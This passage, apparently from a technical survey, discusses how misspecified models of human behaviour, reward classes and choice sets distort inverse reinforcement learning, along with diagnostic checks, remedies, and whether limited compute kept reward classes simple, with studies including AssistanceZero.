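Hong and colleagues first prove that when actions are continuous, any dataset could have come from a person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model's predictions but whose reward is far from the inferred one. For example, suppose someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the reward has one parameter, which is near 0 if they like low numbers and near 1 if they like high ones. This person likes low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is narrow enough, their behaviour is almost identical to what the model predicts. But if the one recorded choice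 happens to be 1, the method infers that they like high numbers. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

Their second result gives a condition that rules such cases out:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The condition is that the log-probability of each action always curves downwards by at least c as the reward parameters vary. The likelihood then has a single peak, and a small error in the model can't move that peak far. With c = 1 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 0.04, so the parameters are typically off by no more than 0.2. Halving the 0.2 limit requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

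The condition can fail in very simple problems. In one 3-by-3 grid, going up is the best move if the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone goes up, the likelihood therefore has two peaks, and a slight error in the model can determine which peak is higher.

Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged how the environment works or were still learning the task. The researchers also trained a model to copy ten real people playing a game called Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. The inferred reward consistently improved as the assumed behaviour got closer to the actual behaviour. This is encouraging, but in every experiment they inferred only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, and larger reward classes leave much more room for ambiguity.

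People may also behave differently when they know that someone is learning from them. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, used data from 60 people who moved through a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or lost them two points. In half the conditions people played normally, and in the other half they earned a bonus if a learner who saw their route did well. The rewards were then inferred with two models, one for ordinary players and one for teachers. The ordinary model was more accurate even for people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of them. The ordinary model also needs less computation, because the teaching model has to plan for the learner's changing beliefs as well as for moves on the grid.

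### Which deviations each model tolerates

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) looked for guarantees that hold for every possible reward. They assumed unlimited data and asked which deviations from the assumed model still yield a reward with the right optimal policies, or the right ranking of all policies.

| Assumed model | Optimal policies still right | Ranking of all policies still right |
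|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | No deviation | Not guaranteed even if the model is correct |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any deviation in which the best actions remain the most frequent | Wrong α only |
| Maximum-entropy | No simple description | Wrong weight on randomness only |

The Boltzmann model is therefore the most robust of the three. If our driver takes the better road 60% of the time, for whatever reason, the inferred reward will rank that road higher. The size of the difference may still be wrong, which can matter when comparing mixed or second-best policies.

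None of the models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Suppose a driver in a hurry has a discount factor of 0.95, but the program assumes 0.9. Potential shaping with a potential of h on the first scenic stretch adds 0.9h to the reward for turning off and subtracts h one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 these cancel, so the program can't rule out any value of h. With the driver's true discount factor, they change the value of the scenic road by −0.05h. If h = −40, the scenic road gains 2, which is enough to make it look better.

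In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure such errors with a STARC distance scaled to run from 0 to 1. They prove that any error in the discount factor or the transitions, however small, can lead to a distance of about 0.5, at which the two rewards have almost nothing in common. They also prove that no model in which behaviour varies smoothly with the reward can guarantee a small reward error when the observed behaviour is slightly off. For example, if we make the driver's preference weak by dividing the hurry reward by 1,000, the driver takes the short road 50.04% of the time, compared with 49.96% under the opposite reward. A tiny error in measuring the behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference, although the mistake would matter little to a driver with such a weak preference.

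Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between parameters, since rewards that rank policies in opposite ways can have very similar parameters. They also object that the bound assumes a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare, and that its curvature condition is hard to interpret. Their own results are for the worst case, so one bad pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. The discount example needs a potential of −40 in a problem whose real rewards are 0 and −1. A prior that favours small rewards would make that candidate improbable, and a reward class with one weight per type of road couldn't represent it. A small reward class can therefore protect against some errors in the model of the person, but it is also more likely to leave out something the person wants.

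A more direct approach is to improve the model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models that allow for risk aversion, or for people who discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. Learning the model from data is harder. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that when the model and the reward are learned together from the same data, a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out useless solutions. For example, one such solution is that the person is perfectly rational and wants only to behave the way they do.

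### Options the person never considered

The likelihood compares what someone did with what they could have done, so it also depends on knowing their options. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging is all they notice. A robot that assumes they also considered the cheaper, larger bag will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

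The same can happen at the fork. If our driver doesn't know that the scenic road exists, taking the short road is no evidence of their preferences. But after three such mornings, the usual calculation favours the hurry reward over the scenery reward by about 200 to 1.

Freedman and colleagues simulated 24 cases of each of five kinds of error in four grid worlds with patches of lava. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the error helped.

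| Options the robot assumes | Best option open to the person? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too many | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too many | No | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | No | 2.06 |

Swapping the real and assumed options turns either of the errors in the first two rows into the other. In the last row, the robot can learn the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person can choose only between two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot assumes that the person had several better routes and not the other bad one, the person seems to have picked the worst route available, and the robot infers that they like walking through lava.

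Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest assuming too many options when in doubt, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. The evidence is thin, because the median loss was zero for every kind of error and the high mean in the last row comes from a few extreme cases, with losses of up to 24.7. Assuming too many options is also the mistake in the peanut example.

### Checks, starting with the quickest

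We can first compare the best candidate's fit with chance, which needs no new planning. For two-way choices, guessing gives an average log-probability of ln 0.5, or −0.69. Candidate A scores exactly that and B scores −0.92, so neither beats guessing. We can also compare a candidate's predictions with the choices people made. If it gives one option a probability of 0.9 in each of 20 choices, people should pick that option about 18 times. If the candidate is correct, there is only about a 1% chance that they pick it 14 times or fewer.

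A poor fit may only mean that the person is indifferent or careless, so asking some questions twice can help. If the repeated answers usually agree but no candidate predicts them, something is missing from the rewards or from the model of the person. If they agree only half the time, no reward could predict them well. A good fit doesn't prove that a reward is correct. For example, the hurry reward gives a probability of 0.83 to every choice made by the driver who doesn't know about the scenic road.

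The next check is prediction on held-out data, which guards against overfitting by a rich reward class. In the mini-golf study, it also showed that the linear reward class was too simple. Holding out whole situations, such as all the mornings when the slip road was open, is best because random holdouts resemble the training data too closely. Each new environment requires another planning run for each candidate.

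This check is less reliable for choosing between models of the person. Milli and Dragan give an example with two possible wants and three actions. Each row covers one want and shows the probability that each of two models assigns to each action, along with how often people with that want took it.

| Want | Model 1 | Model 2 | Observed counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 2, 1, 0 |
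| Second | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 0, 2, 4 |

The first model makes the observed actions four times as probable as the second does. But the second model is better at inferring what people want from the middle action, the only one that leaves any doubt. It gives the actual wants of the three people who took that action a combined probability of 4/27 (0.148), compared with 1/8 (0.125) for the first model. If some people's wants are known, as in a laboratory study, it is better to compare the models on how well they infer those wants than on how probable they make the actions.

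A third check is to fit α separately for each candidate. If someone's best-fitting α is about 3 on most tasks but on a new task falls to 0.2 under every candidate, the new task probably involves something the reward class lacks. Bobu and colleagues warn that this works less well with expressive reward classes. Some candidate can usually explain any single demonstration, so a missing feature looks like a little noise. It may take many varied demonstrations before no candidate can explain them all.

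Different kinds of feedback can also contradict each other, and combining them hides the conflict. Suppose we tell the driver about the scenic road and ask on five different days which road they would prefer, and they choose the scenic one every time. The answers favour the scenery reward by about 3,800 to 1, while the three mornings of driving favoured the hurry reward by 200 to 1. Together they give the scenery reward a posterior probability of 95%, which looks like an ordinary, fairly confident result. Computing separate posteriors for the driving and the answers reveals that one of the likelihoods must be wrong. This takes no extra planning, because both use the same Q-values.

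Watching a trained policy is the last check because it takes a full planning or training run. It can reveal mistakes that the other checks miss, as in the Fetch-Reach experiment, where the robot trained on the better-fitting reward stopped short of its target. People should watch the policy in situations where the top candidates disagree and be free to object to things that no feature describes.

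### Remedies and their costs

If someone can work out what the missing feature is, we can add it. To find it, we can look at the choices that the best candidate predicted worst. If most of them involve the cliff road, we can ask the driver about cliffs. For a linear reward with stored successor features, adding a feature means solving one more system of equations per stored policy, or about 3 million operations in the 144-state grid world. If the features come from a pretrained network, adding one may mean training the network again. In an exhaustive search, each new feature also multiplies the number of candidates.

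Adding features also takes more data. Bobu and colleagues point out that a single correction is far too little to identify a missing feature, because so many features could explain it. Expanding the reward class after every surprise risks overfitting to the latest data, and even a very large class may leave something out.

Cautious updates limit the damage in the meantime. The robot-arm method needs a set of pushes whose purpose is known, so that it can learn to recognize irrelevant ones, and it must find the gentlest equivalent push for each feature after every correction. Giving all the data less weight is simpler. For example, taking the square root of each likelihood reduces candidate A's posterior probability from 99% to about 90%. But the method then needs twice as much data to reach the same confidence when the reward class is right, and with enough data A's posterior probability will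 still approach 100%.

The third remedy is to include a "none of these" candidate, which in its simplest form gives every option the same probability. In the opening example, A and this candidate would each have a posterior probability of just under 50%, which is much more accurate. When the reward class is adequate, the extra candidate does little harm. A reward that gives each of the 20 choices a probability of 0.7 is favored over it by more than 800 to 1.

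Random guessing is easy to beat, though. Over 20 held-out choices, a reward that gives each choice a probability of 0.55 is favoured over guessing by nearly 7 to 1, even if the person's answers follow a clear pattern that the reward misses. A better "none of these" candidate is a model that predicts choices directly from the options, without any reward, as behavioural cloning does. If this model gives each of the 20 choices a probability of 0.8, it is favoured over the reward by about 1,800 to 1. The model needs enough training data, but it doesn't require planning.

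When the program selects "none of these", it needs a fallback. For similar situations, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification, ignore the input and carry on, or give more weight to the parts of the task it is more confident about. Including the uncertainty in the planning problem would be more thorough, but it takes too much computation in large problems. Asking takes the person's time, but it is the only one of these responses that can reveal which feature is missing.

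## Whether limited compute keeps reward classes simple

A reward class can lack a feature because nobody thought of it, or because including it would have taken too much computation. The second explanation is plausible because many methods reduce planning by imposing some restriction. The table shows what each group of methods requires.

| Methods | Reward class | Environment | Model of the person |
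|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | A handful of parameters | Known transitions or a simulator | Any that a program can simulate |
| Bayesian optimisation | Two or three parameters in published IRL tests | Simulator | Any that a program can simulate |
| PolicyWalk | One number per state, with few states | Known transitions | Boltzmann-rational |
| ValueWalk | Works best with one number per state or per action | Known or recorded transitions | Boltzmann-rational |
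| Economists' choice-probability estimator | Weighted sum of known features | Transitions estimated from data | Optimal, with independent hidden influences |
| Successor features and pretrained policies | Weighted sum of fixed features | Same transitions as in training | Boltzmann-rational or near-optimal |
| Maximum-entropy gradient methods | Linear or neural network | Known transitions | Maximum-entropy |
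| Adversarial and single-loop methods | Neural network | Simulator or real experience | Roughly maximum-entropy |
| Ranked trajectories and reward models | Neural network | Not needed for scoring | Bradley–Terry |

Small and linear reward classes mostly appear in methods that plan separately for every candidate reward or plan in advance. Neural networks appear in methods where one planning run improves all the parameters at once, or where scoring a reward takes no planning. We would expect this pattern if planning limited the reward class. But the models of the person in the last column vary less than the reward classes in the second, because nearly every method treats people as noisy maximisers. Limited compute may therefore restrict the model of the person more than the reward.

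### What economists say about their own models

Economists have acknowledged choosing models they could solve. *Training Neural Networks Embedded in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Oğuz and Bray, 2026) explains that classic estimators use linear rewards to reduce computation. With a nonlinear reward, a program has to solve a Bellman equation at every step of the search for the reward's parameters, instead of once per feature at the start. A linear reward also nearly always gives the likelihood a single peak, so one search is enough.

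A linear reward needs many features to be flexible. If five curves are enough to describe how a reward depends on one variable, covering every combination of curves across six variables takes 5⁶ = 15,625 features, each with its own weight. Economists who want a short list therefore have to decide in advance which combinations matter.

In Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, extra parameters also require extra planning. Finding which way to adjust them means solving one system of equations per parameter. A full Newton step, which also uses the curvature of the likelihood, has traditionally required another system for every pair of parameters, including each parameter paired with itself. That makes 65 systems for ten parameters and about 500,000 for a thousand. The maximum-entropy method maximizes the same likelihood with much less work, because each planning run shows which way to adjust every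 parameter. Part of the pressure to use few parameters therefore came from the algorithm rather than the problem.

Rawat and Rust describe two further assumptions, both about the hidden influences on people's choices, as restrictive and link them to computation. The first is that the influences follow a bell-like extreme-value distribution, which gives a formula for the choice probabilities, whereas a normal distribution would require numerical approximation. Economists also assume that the influences are independent over time, so a driver with a headache today is no more likely to have one tomorrow. If the influences persisted, they would become part of the state, and with ten levels for each of four actions, 144 states would become 1.44 million. Rust introduced this model, so the explanation is close to first-hand, but it concerns the model of the person and not the reward.

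Limited compute can also restrict the reward class when states are merged to save work. In *A Data-Driven State Aggregation Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Geng, Nassif and Manzanares (2023) merge states before running Rust's algorithm and derive error bounds that show the trade-off between accuracy, computation and data. Cutting 10,000 states to 1,000 reduces the work in each policy evaluation a thousandfold. But if a program merges the two scenic stretches at the driver's fork, it can no longer give the cliff a separate reward.

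However, economists didn't always choose the easier model. As Oğuz and Bray point out, Rust warned in 1987 that models with closed-form solutions have limitations that make them poor candidates for empirical work. The nested algorithm let economists use more realistic models but required more computation.

The linear rewards in IRL theory are weaker evidence. Van der Laan and colleagues note that early IRL methods often used them, but these rewards may have been useful mainly for proofs. In 2004, for example, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed that a learner can match the expert's performance by matching the expert's feature totals. This works because the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Linear rewards also aren't necessarily simple. With one feature for each of 144 states, a linear class contains every possible state reward.

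### What happens when planning gets cheaper

Oğuz and Bray provide the closest thing to a test. Their estimator looks for parameters that come as close as possible to satisfying a compressed set of the equations that hold at the best fit, rather than maximising the likelihood directly. Before the search starts, the program solves slightly more Bellman equations than there are parameters, so it can then check new parameters quickly. This cut the time between updates of a neural network reward from hours to seconds. Searching from 1,000 starting points took only 7.7 times as long as searching from one.

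The solutions computed in advance don't depend on how the network is arranged, so a researcher can compare many reward classes in little more time than it takes to fit one. These savings make richer rewards practical, but compute still limits how complex they can be. A network with 1,000 weights needs just over 1,000 solutions, and one the size of the Google Maps reward, with 360 million parameters, would need more than 360 million.

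Oğuz and Bray also cite several studies, the earliest from 2020, that use neural networks for rewards in static choice models, where choices have no later consequences and there is nothing to plan. They present their own work as extending this to dynamic models. Both kinds of model come from the same field, with similar habits and aims, so the delay fits the view that planning kept economists from using neural networks in dynamic models sooner. But the delay may also reflect that rewards in dynamic models are harder to determine from data.

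### Large rewards in machine learning

Limited compute does not always keep rewards simple. Markus Wulfmeier and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy IRL with deep neural networks in 2015. The following year, Chelsea Finn and colleagues used neural network rewards for continuous control, running the inner loop for only a few steps per reward update to keep the computation manageable. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study that used the full text of chapters to infer what readers of serialised fiction want. For language models, Frick and colleagues tested a reward model with 340 billion parameters.

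These examples are compatible with the narrower claim that the reward class stays small when every candidate needs its own planning run. Reward models need no planning, and Finn and colleagues shortened the inner loop. Google Maps is the strongest counterexample because its planner considers every alternative route, but route finding is unusually easy to speed up.

### Other reasons to keep rewards simple

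Even unlimited computation can't identify the correct reward when several fit the data equally well. In a grid world with 144 states and four actions, a reward for every state and action has 576 numbers. The choice probabilities contain only 432 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. At least 144 numbers therefore have to come from assumptions, and limiting the reward to a few parameters is one way to make those assumptions.

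Scarce data also pushes researchers towards simple models. *A Recursive Partitioning Approach for Dynamic Discrete Choice Modeling* (2022) considers choices that may depend on a very large number of variables, when no theory identifies which ones matter. Computing a value for every combination of the variables is infeasible, and so is estimating choice probabilities for combinations that rarely occur in the data. A faster computer would solve only the first problem. When limited compute and scarce data both favour the same simple model, we can't tell from the model alone which of them was responsible.

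Some researchers want a reward that people can understand. In a 2025 study summarised by Rawat and Rust, Yuebing Liang and colleagues trained a deep model of people's travel decisions, then fitted a simple choice model to its predictions to obtain interpretable preferences. They had already trained the complex model, so limited compute can't be why they wanted the simple one.

Researchers may also want confidence intervals. According to van der Laan and colleagues, classical economic methods provide them for rewards with a few parameters, while flexible IRL methods generally don't. This justifies choosing a simple class only if the class is right, because otherwise the intervals can be invalid.

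### More realistic models of people

If someone has false beliefs or gives in to temptation, a program that treats them as a noisy maximiser can infer the wrong reward, whichever reward class it uses. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) inferred preferences together with such biases. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which in its simplest form divides a reward d steps away by 1 + d.

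Suppose someone values a vegetarian café at 18 and a doughnut shop at 10. The café is five steps away and the shop three, on the same road. At the start the café is worth 18/6 = 3 and the shop 10/4 = 2.5, so the person sets off for the café. One step from the shop, the doughnuts are worth 10/2 = 5 and the café 18/4 = 4.5, so they stop for doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call a person who doesn't foresee this naive. A sophisticated person foresees it and would take a detour that adds one step but avoids the shop, because the café would still be worth 18/7 = 2.57 at the start, more than the shop's 2.5.

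To predict either route, a program has to work out both what the person plans now and what they will want later. It therefore needs a value for every combination of state and delay, which over 20 steps means about 20 times as many values as usual. The number of tests grows as well. With ten possible values for each of two restaurants, there are 100 candidate rewards. Adding ten beliefs about whether a shop is open, ten levels of noise, and 21 kinds of discounting (none, or ten rates each for naive and sophisticated people) would raise that to 210,000 combinations. Testing them all would take over two hours instead of four seconds at 38 milliseconds each, or 24 years instead of four days at an hour each.

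Extra reward parameters multiply the number of tests just as extra bias parameters do, so this multiplication alone doesn't show that biases are harder to include. But the usual shortcuts save less computation when biases vary than when rewards do. For example, the same successor features work for any linear reward, but each discount rate or set of beliefs about the environment requires new ones.

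Evans and colleagues kept the computation manageable by using a small grid world and a limited set of values for each quantity, which let them score every combination exactly. In one test, a person went to a doughnut shop twice and took a long route to the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same routes, 54% also thought the person preferred the café. The model's inferences therefore somewhat resemble people's, but they couldn't be checked against a true preference because the person was fictional.

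Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, show more directly how computation can restrict a model of the person. They infer how quickly someone forgets what they have seen, which requires tracking everything the person might misremember. With |S| states and t steps, the exact calculation takes on the order of |S|ᵗ × t! operations, or about 4 × 10¹⁶ for ten states and ten steps. Approximating it with 100 simulated memories for each of 100 possible memory limits takes about a million operations.

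The program also needs a policy for each memory limit. Because training these policies takes a lot of computation, Zhu and colleagues trained them in advance for a small set of limits and chose an inference method that never proposes a new limit. In a simulated maze, the method recovered the true limit from fewer than 100 steps. But it assumes the reward is known and infers only the person's memory limit, so inferring both would take more tests.

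Some realistic models need little extra computation. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, criticise the usual practice of computing optimal choices and then adding noise. They instead assume that people stop planning early, and infer both each person's goals and how long they plan. If the planner is value iteration, the values after one sweep describe someone who looks one step ahead, those after two sweeps describe someone who looks two steps ahead, and so on. A single run of 135 sweeps can therefore test 135 planning budgets, with little extra work beyond storing the intermediate results.

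### AssistanceZero

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share a reward that only the person knows at the start. The assistant has to act while still uncertain about the reward, and its actions can affect what it learns. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) explains that finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues write in *AssistanceZero* (2025) that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex settings, partly for this reason. Earlier studies mostly considered ten or fewer possible rewards, while theirs used more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each block correctly placed or removed earns 1 point, and each mistake loses 1.

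As building proceeds, the assistant uses a neural network to estimate the probability that each of ten block types belongs at each of 1,100 locations, without ever listing the possible houses. These 11,000 probabilities are enough to estimate the reward for the next block, because that reward depends on only one location. The assistant then searches ahead, using the network to predict both the rewards and what the person will do next.

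The reward class is therefore enormous but simple in form. It can represent the goal of building any house that fits in the grid, but not a person's wish to build the roof themselves.

The AssistanceZero assistant trained for 8.2 million steps and ran 100 search simulations at each one, for a total of about 820 million passes through the network. Most of this computation happens during training, since turning off the search afterward did not change the results. Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the person's building actions from 200 to 158. The best assistant trained with the standard algorithm PPO built 7%, although it also had fewer training steps and no search. In a study with 16 people, the AssistanceZero assistant significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human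 expert.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight models of the person, four of which are in the table. The prediction loss is the average negative log-probability of real people's actions, so lower is better.

| Model of the person | Prediction loss | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser trained with PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser trained with search | 6.85 | 100% |
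| Imitation of recorded players | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

A loss of 1.89 corresponds to giving the person's actual action a probability of about one in seven, and a loss of 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The two reward maximisers also produced the worst assistants of all eight models. These results are experimental evidence that the model of the person can matter a great deal even when the reward class contains the correct reward.

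The PPO model took 32 million steps of training, whereas the imitation model learned from 18 recorded sessions with five players, so this comparison doesn't show that better models of people need more computation. But Laidlaw and colleagues had given each player a plan, so they knew what every player wanted. Reward inference usually has no such labels, so the scarce resource here is behaviour from people whose wants are already known. Assuming that people maximise their reward is a way to do without such data.

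### The missing experiment

The time savings that Oğuz and Bray report and the comparison of human models by Laidlaw and colleagues are measurements. The claims that limited computing power led researchers to use linear rewards, independent hidden influences or tiny sets of goals are researchers' remarks about their own fields. They deserve some weight, but people who introduce a faster method have a reason to describe computation as the main obstacle.

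A proper test would give teams the same data but different amounts of compute, and let them choose any reward class and any model of the person. For example, teams could get 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 GPU-hours, and either 100 or 10,000 demonstrations. With ten teams in each of these eight conditions, the experiment would take about 22,000 GPU-hours, less than twice what the final Google Maps model took. The demonstrations should come from simulated people with known rewards and realistic biases, so that the organisers can measure how well each inferred reward works in a new environment.

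If compute is the main limit, teams with larger compute budgets should choose richer reward classes given the same demonstrations. If data is the main limit, the choice should depend mostly on the number of demonstrations. Some teams should also get demonstrations from a second environment, to test whether teams choose simple rewards because demonstrations from one environment aren't enough to distinguish complex ones. Teams could also use extra compute to improve their model of the person while keeping the reward simple, so the organisers should record each team's choice of both reward class and model of the person.

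An automated search over reward classes, run with the same budgets and data, could help test whether limited compute keeps rewards simple. If the search got better results from a neural network with 10 GPU-hours, but most teams with that budget still chose a linear reward, habit or a preference for readable results would explain that choice better than limited compute.
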